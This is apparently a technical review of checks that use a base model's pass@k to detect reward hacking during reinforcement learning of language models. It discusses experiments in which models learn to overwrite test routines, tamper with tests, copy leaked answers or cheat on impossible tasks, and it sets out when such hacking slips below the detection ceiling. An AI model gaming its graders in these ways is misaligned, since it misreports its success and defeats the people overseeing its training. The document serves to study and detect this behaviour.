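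In the same run, success on the training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1% between the fifth pass and the end of training, while success on the held-out MATH500 stayed at about 72%. The model was learning something about the training problems that did not carry over to MATH500. Expansion on the training set could therefore be larger than the published benchmark figures suggest. Some of it might be remembered final answers, which would count as honest or not depending on whether the trusted verifier reads the reasoning.

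*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that applying RL directly to unfinished pretraining checkpoints raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K. The gain at 32 attempts could still come from solutions that the checkpoint already finds once in a few hundred attempts, so the result is consistent with RL expanding what the model can solve but doesn't prove it. The paper also reports that checkpoints with a higher pass@k generally have a higher pass@k after RL. This supports using the base model's pass@k as a guide to what training will reach, though not necessarily as a limit.

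### Partial credit

The largest honest gains come from runs that rewarded the model for partly correct answers. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces DELTA, a set of generated programming problems for testing whether RL can teach a procedure that the base model can't carry out. One part adapts Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a text language for the factories, so no solution in it could have appeared in pretraining data. In the HAS family of problems, a factory must accept only robots whose tape contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. The base model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of these problems in 128 attempts each.

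GRPO with a pass/fail reward made no progress because the groups contained no accepted programs to learn from. Sun and colleagues then rewarded the model for the share of test cases that each program passed. This reward stopped improving after about 100 steps, and the model still almost never passed every test. But when they continued training with the pass/fail reward, the model's pass rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then jumped to nearly 100%. They call this sudden rise grokking, a term for a long plateau followed by abrupt learning.

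All three versions of the check would flag this run, and measuring the base model with more attempts would probably not have changed that. In the 450 steps before the jump, the run made about 466 attempts at each of its 742 training problems, compared with the 128 used to measure the base model. But training with the pass/fail reward alone failed, which suggests that the base model's success rate was extremely low. The reward curve doesn't rule out an exploit, because a model that found one could also show a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise.

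The evidence that this gain was honest comes from the design of the task. Sun and colleagues kept 100 HAS problems out of training, so a perfect score on the family can't come from memorising particular solutions. But those problems have the same kind of tests as the training problems, so a trick that worked on the whole family would pass them too. The language leaves little room for tricks, because a factory can only remove tape, add tape and route robots by colour. It can't read the tests or alter the grader.

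Partial credit also makes the reward unsuitable for the comparison. A factory that accepts every robot passes every test where acceptance is correct, so a wrong program earns some reward. The check therefore doesn't work for a run that logs only the partial reward.

Partial credit doesn't always work. On a harder Manufactoria family, the share of tests passed rose a little and then stalled, and the model never produced a complete solution. Partial credit also isn't always necessary. In another DELTA experiment, a pass/fail reward was enough for the same model to learn to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, because it could already solve a few of the easiest problems. Its success rate jumped to about 70% near step 200. It then solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined features it had never trained on together, up from close to zero.

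Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, used partial credit on problems that no model could have memorised. They generated random arithmetic expressions with up to 20 steps, trained models on 700 problems with either five or ten steps, and tested them on 300 others. The exact answers have many decimals, so a pass/fail reward would almost never pay. For an answer a and a correct value b, they used

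$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|, 1) - 0.5\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+10^{-6}}, 1\right)$$

With partial credit, an answer of 6,490 receives a reward of about 0.79 when the correct value is 6,490.42, and an answer of 6,500 receives about 0.50. The ceiling was the best reward among 16 samples from the base model, the partial-credit counterpart of pass@16. With accurate rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B exceeded it on both five-step and ten-step problems. Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers produced at most small, unstable gains, and rewarding every wrong answer and no right ones quickly destroyed the model's performance. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct did not exceed its ceiling even with accurate rewards.

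The controls show that the gain needed accurate feedback, so the model didn't just learn the answer format. They don't test the reward formula, which gives about half credit for a rough estimate of a large number, so the improvement could include better estimates as well as more exact calculations. The ceiling is also low because it allows only sixteen attempts. Wu, Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to Qwen's accuracy on single steps, which training carried over to longer calculations. If so, this is the many-step case on a small scale, and Llama, which they judge to be weaker at mathematics, had less single-step accuracy to carry over.

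### Curricula and outside help

A curriculum trains a model on problems in a chosen order, usually from easier to harder. Sun and colleagues tried one on Manufactoria as an alternative to partial credit. They trained the model on basic problem families, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty, and then on HAS. The model reached almost complete success on HAS when the intermediate family involved matching tape patterns, but not when it involved reading the tape as a number. Intermediate training raised the chance of success on HAS only when the two tasks shared a structure.

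In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a curriculum around the base model's pass@k. They sampled each training problem 256 times with each of three random seeds and sorted the problems into five levels by how many attempts the first success took. A stronger model then wrote 20 to 43 worked solutions to problems that took close to 256 attempts or weren't solved within that limit. They fine-tuned the model being trained on these solutions, then trained it with GRPO on problems in a chosen range of difficulty. They ran three such rounds on five models with seven or eight billion parameters.

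On MATH500 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, the curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The five base models left 538 problems unsolved in total, and curriculum training made 226 of them solvable. For three of the models, the researchers also counted changes among the 1,948 training problems, which are the ones that matter for the ceiling check.

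| Model | Never solved before training | Of these, solvable afterwards | Solved before, unsolved afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61 | 21 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 113 | 77 | 9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 88 | 44 | 4 |

Two draws from an unchanged model should show about as many gains as losses, so the counts for the last two models are strong evidence of real expansion. The evidence is much weaker for Qwen2.5-7B. Version B would work badly on the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model, because up to 77 of its 113 never-solved problems could raise flags without any hacking. Version A would hardly be affected, because those 77 problems are only 4% of the training set. Even if the model solved all of them every time, its reward could exceed the ceiling by at most four points.

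The starting scores in these results look suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model distilled to write long solutions, solved only 15.2% of MATH500 with one attempt and 78.2% with 256. A tight limit on answer length or a strict answer format could produce such scores. If so, the base model may be able to solve some of the 226 problems under better conditions. Cai, Fang and colleagues also counted correct answers without checking the reasoning, so they can't rule out guesses or exploits.

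The worked solutions matter as much as the order of the problems, because learning from them makes the original ceiling out of date, as distillation does on a larger scale. The method already corrects for this by measuring pass@k again at the start of every round. For the Instruct model, nearly all of the change came in the first round, when the number of never-solved training problems fell from 113 to 41, and it then stayed between 41 and 45.

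### Agents that search in many rounds

An agent works through a task in several turns, such as by searching, reading the results and searching again. This resembles the 20-step calculation, and some of the strongest claims of expansion come from such systems. *KARL* (2026) describes a search agent trained from GLM 4.5 Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu. The trained agent's best result in two attempts was better than the base model's best in sixteen. Of the candidate training questions that the base model never solved in 16 attempts, 37.2% became partly solved after training, even though the developers had left them out of the training data.

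They take this as direct evidence that RL expands what the model can do, but sixteen attempts are too few for that conclusion. If the base model had a 2.9% chance of solving each of those questions on any attempt, it would fail all of the first 16 attempts on 63% of them, and another 16 attempts would solve 37.2% of those failures without any training. The comparison of two attempts with sixteen is harder to attribute to luck. It shows a large gain in efficiency but doesn't establish what the base model could do in several hundred attempts. Neither comparison uses a stricter grader, so neither tests whether the gains come from exploiting the grader.

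*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) uses a larger budget of 64 attempts with up to five search rounds each. On comparison questions, the RL-trained agent solved five that the base agent never solved, and never solved one that the base agent did. If gains and losses were equally likely, at least five of the six differences would be gains 11% of the time. On MATH-500 problems, which were outside the training data, the trained agent gained three and lost three, which is consistent with no change in capability.

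Tools are another source of false alarms. A base model sampled without the search engine or calculator available in training will fail on problems it could solve with them. Even with the same tools, a base model that rarely uses them well may seem unable to solve a task, and a little training in using them can then produce large, legitimate gains.

### Why the training set matters most

Across these studies, the risk of a false alarm in version A depends mainly on the share of the training set that the base model never solves, because honest training can't exceed the ceiling by more than that share. The share was between 3% and 6% for the three models in the curriculum study, 32.8% on the Omni-MATH training problems and 100% on HAS.

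The published results suggest that ordinary RL exceeds the ceiling only slightly. If it reliably solved 21% of the problems the base model never solved, the highest share for an RL model in the MATH-Beyond table, the limit for honest training on Omni-MATH would be about 74%. Partial credit, a teacher's solutions, or a mixture of short and long tasks could raise that limit much further, and a reward above the ceiling would then be weak evidence of hacking.

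Developers often remove the hardest problems before training because these waste rollouts. KARL's training set excluded every question that the base model had solved in none or all of its 16 attempts. The base model had therefore solved every remaining question at least once, so a ceiling computed from those same attempts would be 100%, which neither honest training nor hacking could exceed.

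## When a learned exploit passes the ceiling

A learned exploit is a way of fooling the deployed verifier that the base model rarely or never uses but that becomes common through training. The ceiling check should catch this kind of hacking most easily, because an exploit missing from the base model's samples can't raise the ceiling. Several research groups have deliberately produced such exploits in environments where they could also measure true success. They don't appear to have published pass@k curves for their base models on the training problems, so it takes some assumptions to judge whether version A (average reward against the ceiling) or version B (new passes on never-solved problems) would have raised a flag.

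### A planted loophole in LeetCode problems

The clearest case comes from experiments with Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 992 medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. The researchers left a flaw in the grader that let an answer replace the routine that runs the tests. The prompt named the routine but didn't tell the model that it could change it. An answer counted as a hack if it passed the model's own routine but failed the real tests, which served as the trusted verifier.

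The untrained model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. The researchers then trained it with GRPO for 200 steps. Each step used 16 problems with 16 rollouts per problem, and over the whole run there were about 52 rollouts per problem. Hacking rose sharply after 80 to 100 steps. The table compares the model before and after training on 113 held-out problems.

| Share of answers | Before training | After training |
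|---|---|---|
| Hacks (fail the real tests) | about 0% | about 79% |
| Correct, but also replace the test routine | about 0% | about 14% |
| Correct in total | about 12% | 14% to 21% |
| Accepted by the deployed verifier | about 12% | at least 93% |

True accuracy was at most 21%, because 79% of the answers failed the real tests. The acceptance rate rose by about 80 percentage points, while true accuracy rose by at most 9. In some runs, the model eventually stopped writing correct solutions alongside its hacks. A model trained on the same problems without the loophole hacked about 0% of the time, so the loophole caused the hacking.

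Version A would very probably have flagged this run by the end. It would have missed the run only if its ceiling were at least 93%, which means the base model would have to solve all but about 70 of the training problems when given 52 attempts at each. The base model solved about 20% of them per attempt. The researchers had removed the problems it solved in all 16 trial attempts but kept those it never solved.

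However, the check would have flagged the exploit late. Suppose the ceiling is 70%, close to the figure for the Omni-MATH training problems, and the honest success rate stays at 20%. Reward then passes the ceiling only when the model uses the exploit in more than 62.5% of the attempts that would otherwise fail.

Version A could miss less complete hacking. In one run with a prompt that explained the test routine in more detail, the model was hacking in about 21% of its answers by the end. With honest success near 20%, the verifier would accept about 41% of answers, far below a 70% ceiling. Under version B, about 98% of the never-solved problems would still have at least one pass in a group of 16 rollouts, if the hacks were spread evenly. In other runs, the researchers used imperfect monitors to penalise or discard suspected hacks. Most of these runs either stayed clean or reached hack rates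 of 40% to 60%. Those hack rates would put acceptance between 60% and 80%, a range that includes the 70% ceiling.

### How a rare exploit takes over

At a rate of 0.09% and 256 rollouts per step, an exploit appears about once every four or five steps, or about 18 times in the first 80 steps. Some of those attempts may have failed. GRPO reinforces the successful ones most strongly on problems the model can't solve honestly. In a group of 16, a single accepted rollout gets an advantage of about +3.9, compared with +1 for each accepted rollout when half the group succeeds.

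Moya and colleagues derive a condition for the growth of hacking in an idealised form of training with exact gradients and continuous updates. Let q be the share of accepted answers that are hacks. Let u be the change in the model's weights that favours correct answers over rejected ones, and v the change that favours hacks over correct answers. The hacked share grows exactly when

$$u \cdot v + q\,|v|^2 > 0$$

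The left-hand term is positive when learning to prefer correct answers over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct answers. It can also be negative, which slows the growth of hacking. The right-hand term is never negative and grows with q, so hacking reinforces itself once it is common.

In the LeetCode run, hacks made up at most about 0.5% of accepted answers at the start and about 85% at the end. The self-reinforcing term was therefore tiny before the rise in hacking and large afterwards, which fits how sudden the rise was. But the condition describes one moment of training and doesn't predict when a rise will come. A reward curve can also have this shape without hacking, as in the Manufactoria experiment, where honest success jumped after a long plateau.

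Version B could have given a warning before the rise. If the base model can't honestly solve 30% of the problems, about four or five of the 18 early exploits would fall on problems that 256 base samples failed to solve. Honest new passes would be flagged too, but an answer that replaces the test routine is easy to spot, so anyone who read the flagged answers would probably recognise the trick from one example.

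### More samples can hide the exploit

Taking more samples from the base model reduces false alarms in version B, but it can also make the check miss a rare exploit. Versions A and B use the deployed verifier, so a problem counts as solved if even one of the base model's k attempts succeeds through an exploit.

The table shows the effect of a 0.09% exploit rate spread evenly over all problems. It assumes that, without hacking, the base model solves 700 of 1,000 problems at every k shown and can't solve the other 300. It also counts every attempted hack as successful, which slightly overstates the effect.

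| Attempts per problem (k) | Problems with at least one exploit | Version A's ceiling | Of the 300 unsolvable problems, left on version B's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.4% | 70.4% | 296 |
| 52 | 4.6% | 71.4% | 286 |
| 256 | 21% | 76.2% | 238 |
| 1,024 | 60% | 88.1% | 119 |
| 4,096 | 97.5% | 99.2% | 8 |

At 256 attempts, both versions still work on a run that ends with 93% acceptance. At 4,096 attempts, version A can't raise a flag and version B leaves almost no problems to monitor, even though the base model is no better at programming in the bottom row than in the top one.

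The same number of exploits would remove more problems from version B's list if they fell only on the 300 problems that the model can't solve than if they were spread evenly. The exploit rate on those 300 problems would be 0.3%, so 256 attempts would remove 54% of them from the list, and 1,024 attempts would remove 95%. This could happen if the model tends to cheat only after it fails to find a solution.

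The base model's samples can also reveal the exploit before training begins. Measuring the ceiling with 256 attempts on each of the 992 problems would produce about 254,000 answers, and about 229 of them would contain the exploit. Many of those would be the only accepted answer to their problem, so reading the accepted answers on problems with one success in 256 would probably uncover the exploit. Version C automates this step by grading the base model's answers with a trusted verifier.

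### Countdown-Code and the choice of checkpoint

A model can also learn an exploit during the fine-tuning that often precedes reinforcement learning. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces an environment for studying this. The model must combine a set of numbers with arithmetic to reach a target, and it returns one file with its solution and another with the tests. It can earn the reward honestly or by tampering with the tests or the problem. A separate check against the original problem gives the true success rate, which training never uses.

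The researchers asked OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini for 16,000 solutions and kept the 15,599 that passed the tests. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 190, were hacks. They fine-tuned eight models on this data and then trained them with GRPO on new problems. Each problem got 40 rollouts, eight in each of five passes. They also trained the same eight models without the fine-tuning.

Only two of the eight models learned to hack without the fine-tuning, and the other six improved at the real task. After fine-tuning, more models learned to hack, in some cases within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hack rate rose from near zero to 96.3% with greedy decoding and 85.0% with sampling at temperature 1, and its true success rate fell as hacking rose. But Llama-3.1-8B barely hacked even after fine-tuning, and Qwen3-4B's hack rate stayed below 20%.

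When the researchers removed the hacks from the fine-tuning data and repeated the training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hack rate stayed near zero and its true success rate reached about 78%. Honest RL usually ends below the base model's pass@k, so version A's ceiling was probably above 78%. The hacking run's acceptance rate at temperature 1 was at least 85%. Because the task was easy enough for honest training to do well, it is unclear from the published numbers whether version A would have flagged this run, one of the most extreme cases of hacking on record.

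Version B depends on which checkpoint supplies the samples. If the fine-tuned model used the exploit in 1.2% of its answers, as in its training data, at least one exploit would appear in 40 attempts on 38% of problems and in 256 attempts on about 95%. The measured starting rate was near zero, so the real figures may be lower. But o4-mini cheated when it couldn't find a correct solution, so a model that copied this behavior would use the exploit mostly on the hard problems that version B is meant to monitor.

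| Checkpoint and grader | Skills learned in fine-tuning | Exploit learned in fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning, deployed verifier | Missing from the ceiling, so honest training may exceed it | Missing from the ceiling, so hacking stands out |
| After fine-tuning, deployed verifier | Included | Included, so the ceiling may hide it |
| After fine-tuning, trusted verifier (version C) | Included | Excluded |

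Where a trusted verifier exists, as in Countdown-Code, the best choice is to score the fine-tuned checkpoint with it. Without one, comparing both checkpoints under the deployed verifier still identifies problems that the model passes only after fine-tuning. Those passes reflect either a new skill or a copied exploit, and reading a sample of the answers can show which.

The share of hacks in the fine-tuning data affects how well the check works. Khalifa and colleagues further fine-tuned three smaller models on 2,000 solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. All three models began hacking earlier when the share was higher. Qwen2.5-3B ended with a hack rate of about 19% at 5% contamination and about 45% to 52% at the higher levels. A model that hacked at the same rate as its fine-tuning data would use the exploit at least once in 40 attempts on 87% of problems at 5% contamination, and on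 more than 99.9% at 20%. Samples from the models most prone to hacking therefore give the least useful ceiling.

Reward hacking learned on one task can also spread to others. The researchers tested the trained models on HumanEval, the Python benchmark introduced with Codex, with a few tests visible and the rest hidden. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers that passed the visible tests, the share of hacks rose from 3% before fine-tuning to 38% after RL. A language model identified the hacks, and its agreement with human annotators was moderate to substantial. Most of the hacks wrote the visible tests' expected results into the program, which is a different trick from the one learned in Countdown-Code. So in a run with several kinds of problem, a loophole in one kind could raise the reward on others.

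### A model trained without the loophole

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* defines a hacking model by comparing its reward with what the same training earns without the loophole. The clean Countdown-Code run provides that baseline. The hacking version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct meets this definition, with an acceptance rate of at least 85% against 78% for the clean run, even though version A might have missed it.

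The researchers planted two kinds of loophole in mathematics and coding tasks: prompts that contained the correct answer, and verifiers that accepted a whole class of wrong answers. They trained each model until it earned more than its clean counterpart. In a separate mathematics experiment, they made the leaked answer harder to use by replacing it with a calculation of one to three steps. The models took longer to learn the exploit, but all reached a reward close to 1.0.

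A ceiling from the base model would probably fail to catch a model that copies leaked answers. The fairest ceiling samples the base model with the same prompts as in training, so the base model also sees the answers. If it copied them in only 5% of its attempts, it would solve 96% of the problems within 64 attempts, and training reward could barely exceed the ceiling. In the coding runs with leaked solutions, the model was already hacking at the earliest checkpoint the researchers tested, which suggests that the exploit is easy to find. The same problem arises when the verifier accepts a class of wrong answers that the base model often writes anyway.

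A trained reference avoids this problem, but it can miss partial hacking. A model that replaces some of its honest solutions with hacks may earn no more reward than the clean model, as Qwen2.5-3B might have done with a 19% hack rate.

The researchers accept that a clean reference model is rarely available, so they set their detection threshold using the model as it was before RL. They cut off the model's reasoning at several points, make it answer immediately, and measure how early it can earn the reward. If it can do so earlier than the pre-RL model, they treat this as a sign of hacking. They note that the threshold becomes less sensitive if the pre-RL model already uses the loophole. A pass@k ceiling has the same weakness.

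### How often a new pass is false

The closest published figures for how often a new pass is false come from the experiments with checklist-graded answers. On medical questions, the share of new credits that a panel of stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% with a weak verifier but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one.

The starting rate mostly reflects the verifier's mistakes. On answers from the untrained model, the weak verifier wrongly gave credit in 10.3% of its verdicts on medical criteria, compared with 4.8% for the strong one. Training then pushed the rate up. With the weak verifier, it began near 39% and rose by about 25 points for models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, so larger models in this range were no less prone to the problem.

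If the same rates applied to version B, between two in five and two in three flagged passes would be false with a weak verifier, and about one in five or six with a strong one. A flag on a single problem would be inconclusive with either. These rates may not carry over to programs that run tests, because a checklist criterion is easier to meet by luck than a set of unit tests. The panel is also an imperfect standard, since its unanimous rejections scored about 80 out of 100 for agreement with human experts' labels, on a measure that gives passes and fails equal weight.

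The experiments also show a kind of hacking that a stricter verifier of the same criteria can't catch. After a model was trained on medical questions with the strong verifier, judges who used the checklist preferred its answers to the base model's on 85.8% of prompts, but judges who compared the answers without the checklist preferred the base model's on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer and less accurate. About 90% of the checklist's weight was for including things and only about 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content, so the verifier could award each new credit correctly while the answers got worse.

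### Tasks with no honest solution

The ceiling is known in advance for a task that no honest attempt can pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates such tasks by changing the tests in two coding benchmarks so that they contradict the written instructions. One method changes a single expected result, and the other adds a test that conflicts with an existing one. The model is told to follow the written instructions over the tests, so any pass counts as cheating.

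The rate of cheating varied widely with the setting. GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered tasks with one changed result and 54% of those with conflicting tests from SWE-bench, a set of bug fixes in real software projects. It passed 2.9% of the single-file LiveCodeBench tasks with one changed result. The prompt's wording mattered even more. On LiveCodeBench tasks with conflicting tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loose prompt and 1% with a strict one that told it to stop and report flawed tests. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero but also made the models worse at the original tasks.

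These experiments tested finished models, but the idea also applies during training. The honest success rate on an impossible task is zero for every model and every k, so there is no need to estimate a ceiling by sampling or to assume how much honest training can teach. If the base model already uses the exploit, this doesn't raise the ceiling and hide the hacking. The base model's pass rate on the impossible tasks is the baseline, and a later increase shows how much hacking training has added.

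The test needs relatively few rollouts. At an exploit rate of 0.09%, about 3,300 rollouts on impossible tasks, or about 6.5% of the rollouts in the LeetCode run, would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one pass. At a rate of 5%, 59 rollouts would be enough. These figures are for a model that hacks on impossible tasks as often as on ordinary ones. If the model mostly hacks after failing to find a solution, it would hack more often on impossible tasks, and the test would be more sensitive.

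Passing an impossible task should not earn reward during training. Only hacks can pass these tasks, so in a group of 16 rollouts with one hack, GRPO would give the hack an advantage of +3.9 and teach the behaviour the tasks are meant to detect. The trainer can instead sample the model on them at regular checkpoints without updating its weights.

The tasks must also actually be impossible. Zhong and colleagues had a language model write the changes, then ran the original solution and an empty solution against the altered SWE-bench tests. They discarded the 8.8% of single-result changes and 3.4% of conflicting ones that either solution passed. They couldn't run this check on the LiveCodeBench tasks because those had no standard solutions. A few honest passes there would distort a measured cheating rate of 2.9% much more than a rate as high as GPT-5's 76%.

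## When hacking stays below the ceiling

Some wrong answers pass the deployed verifier even before training. The base model's pass@k counts these inherited errors as successes, which raises the ceiling, so training can make them far more frequent without the reward exceeding it. Even the LeetCode exploit, which appeared in only 0.09% of the untrained model's answers, stays below the ceiling when k is large enough. Many inherited errors are much more common. On MBPP's task 11, every sampled program was wrong but passed the tests. A run that earned full reward on that task without writing one correct program would only equal the ceiling.

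### The same tasks with weak and strong tests

The MBPP audit described earlier, which predicted where false rewards would fall, was part of a larger experiment on inherited errors. Zhang trained the same model with GRPO on the same 250 tasks in two arms, which differed only in whether a program had to pass the original tests or the extra tests from MBPP+ to earn the reward. Each arm had five runs of 400 steps with different random seeds, groups of eight rollouts and no KL penalty. The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters, and Zhang repeated the whole design with two models of similar size from DeepSeek and Meta.

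Zhang labels a result confirmatory if it comes from an analysis fixed before the data existed, and exploratory if it comes from one chosen afterwards. Exploratory results therefore carry less weight.

Training reward was 8.37 points higher with the weak tests. In the published figures, average reward was about 59% in the weak-test arm and 50% in the other arm. About 8.8% of all rollouts in the weak-test arm passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, which accounts for the difference.

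The models' ability barely differed. On 292 held-out tasks, scored with extra tests for both arms, the strong-test arm finished 0.20 points ahead (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74). Zhang had decided beforehand to call the weak tests harmless if the gap was reliably below 1.5 points, and it was, so this result is confirmatory. Both arms improved on the base model by roughly two or three points on the held-out MBPP tasks, so the small gap doesn't come from two failed runs. However, the experiment couldn't reliably detect a true gap between 0.2 and 1.5 points.

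The other two models gave similar results on the training tasks but not on the held-out ones.

| Result | Label | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | deepseek-coder-1.3b | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between a task's leakiness before training and its share of false rewards during training | Confirmatory | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Share of rewarded rollouts that were false, leaky tasks minus the rest | Confirmatory | +43.8 points | +45.6 points | +34.4 points |
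| Share of false positives confirmed as wrong programs | Exploratory | 47.6% | 45.4% | 62.8% |
| Lead of the strong-test arm on leaky held-out tasks | Exploratory | +1.6 points | −1.4 points | Positive but uncertain |

The third row depends on manual rules for telling a wrong program from a faulty extra test. One MBPP task is to find the longest run of capital letters in a string. For this task, the expected outputs in MBPP+ come from a reference solution with a bug, so 48 of the 102 extra tests reject a correct program. Zhang's estimate for the Qwen model fell from 68.8% to 47.6% as the rules excluded more cases of this kind.

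### Errors that predate training

Several results suggest that training didn't teach the models these errors. In the audit of the untrained Qwen model, 15.3% of the answers that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. During training, that share was 14.5% in the first quarter of the run and 15.2% in the last.

Zhang also sampled new answers from the three untrained models on 11 tasks that kept producing false positives, which the paper calls channels. On 9 of the 11, the typical wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' false positives as among the trained models'. Two other ways of averaging give 7 and 10. This test is exploratory, and it is weaker than the count suggests because five of the 11 tasks also appear among Zhang's examples of faulty extra tests, unclear instructions, or correct programs that ran too slowly. The pattern holds on five of the other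 six.

GRPO had opportunities to reinforce wrong programs. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive, so all the positive advantage went to code that failed the stricter tests. The share of such groups still didn't grow. Zhang then ran the two smaller models for 800 steps, and a confirmatory test found no growth in any of the 12 runs. The evidence against growth is good for the DeepSeek model, where the test could have detected a rise of 0.43 points per 100 steps. It is weaker for the Llama model, where the test had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four points over the whole run.

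The runs were also short. Zhang's counts work out to 16 rollouts per step, or about 26 per task over 400 steps, compared with about 230 per task in the Omni-MATH run. Zhang claims the result only for small models and short programs.

This failure is mild because the share of false positives stayed flat. The weak tests inflated the reward from the first step, and training then increased correct and incorrect passes by about the same proportion. The reward overstates the model's ability by about eight points, but the model did not get worse at programming.

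### The check applied to this experiment

Zhang's audit includes enough data to apply the ceiling check. It has no leakiness score for 21 of the 250 training tasks, because none of the base model's 16 answers to those tasks passed the original tests. The base model's pass@16 under the deployed verifier was therefore 229 out of 250, or 91.6%. Average training reward was about 59%, so version A, which compares the reward with the ceiling, would not have raised a flag. Even if there had been several times as many false positives, the reward would still have been far below the ceiling.

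Version B, which looks for new passes on problems the base model never solved, would have had 21 tasks to monitor, none of them among the 77 leaky ones. The audit can mark a task as leaky only if the base model wrote a program that passed the original tests, and version B excludes any task with such a program.

Version C applies the trusted verifier to the base model's answers, so it would have caught some of the 77 leaky tasks. The group counts imply that on about 24 of them, every base-model program that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. Version C would have flagged these tasks before the first training step, though some of the flags would have been due to faulty extra tests. These tasks produced at least 38% of the run's false positives. Version C would not have flagged the other 53 leaky tasks, because the base model wrote at least one program for each that passed both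 sets of tests.

The audit needed only 4,000 base-model answers across the 250 tasks, and it ranked the tasks by how often they would produce false rewards. The base model's samples were therefore more useful for finding where the verifier fails than for setting a limit on reward.

### Why the mix of accepted answers can stay the same

A flat share of false positives is what theory predicts for an idealised form of training that maximises reward minus a KL penalty. Consider one problem. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the base model's probability of giving answer y, $\pi(y)$ the trained model's, and r(y) the verdict, 1 or 0. Training then maximises

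$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where the probabilities $\pi(y)$ must sum to 1. The usual way to handle that condition is a Lagrange multiplier λ. Setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

$$r(y) - \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - \beta - \lambda = 0$$

and solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

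where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. A correct answer and an accepted wrong answer both have r = 1, so training multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}/Z$. Their ratio stays as it was in the base model. Li and colleagues give this proof and credit the result to earlier work.

Suppose the base model gives a correct answer 20% of the time and an accepted wrong one 5% of the time.

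| | Correct | Wrong but accepted | Rejected | Wrong share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 5% | 75% | 20% |
| After training, β = 0.5 | 57% | 14% | 29% | 20% |
| After training, β = 0.1 | 80% | 20% | 0.01% | 20% |

Wrong and correct answers both become up to four times as common. The base model's pass@16 on this problem is 99%, so the average reward over many such problems can barely exceed the ceiling.

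The mix of correct and wrong accepted answers stays fixed only within each problem. Suppose the base model solves one problem honestly on half its attempts, while on a second problem its only accepted answers are wrong and occur on 2% of attempts. Before training, about 4% of all accepted answers are wrong. If training raises acceptance to 100% on both problems, half of all accepted answers are wrong, although the mix hasn't changed on either problem. The ceiling at 256 attempts is above 99% for both, so neither version A nor version B would flag the run, while version C would list the second problem. Li and colleagues therefore calculate the share of accepted answers that are wrong for each problem, then average those shares. In their setting, the pooled share would have risen by 5.7 points even if the mix had not changed on any problem.

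Zhang's runs had no KL penalty, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Without a penalty, and with separate parameters for each problem, ordinary gradient training favours whichever accepted answer is already more common. If two accepted answers have probabilities $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, and V is the model's acceptance rate on the problem, then up to a constant factor

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2} = (\pi_1 - \pi_2)(1 - V)$$

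In the example above, the correct answer's lead over the wrong one would grow. If the base model had given the wrong answer more often, the wrong answer's lead would grow instead. The effect fades as V approaches 1.

### One wrong answer that works on many problems

A real model uses the same weights for every problem, so a reward on one problem changes its answers to others. Li and colleagues designed their multiplication experiment to show how this affects inherited errors. Their network was small enough that they could calculate the probability of each of the 100 possible two-digit answers. They first trained a base model to give the correct answer 44% of the time on average, and included a small amount of training on wrong answers that the verifier would accept. They measured the hack fraction, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, averaged over the problems.

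The hack fraction was 0.128 in the base model. It fell to 0.025 when each of the 64 problems had its own accepted wrong answer, and ended at 0.160 when they all shared one. True accuracy was 97% with separate wrong answers and 84% with a shared one.

The cause is the advantage each answer receives. If the verifier accepts "37" on one problem and rejects it on the other 63, the model gets a negative advantage each time it writes "37" on one of those 63. Each of these updates makes "37" less likely on every problem, including the one where it would pass. If the verifier accepts "37" on every problem, all the updates make it more likely.

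A simplified calculation shows where the balance lies. With an acceptance rate of V, an accepted answer has an advantage of 1 − V and a rejected one −V, leaving out the division by the standard deviation. If the model gives a wrong answer equally often on all 64 problems and the verifier accepts it on m of them, the total push is proportional to

$$m(1-V) - (64-m)V = m - 64V$$

The wrong answer becomes more common if m/64 is greater than V, the model's acceptance rate. At the base model's rate of about 0.475, m must be at least 31 problems. At a rate of 0.9, m must be at least 58, so training can amplify an error early on and suppress it later.

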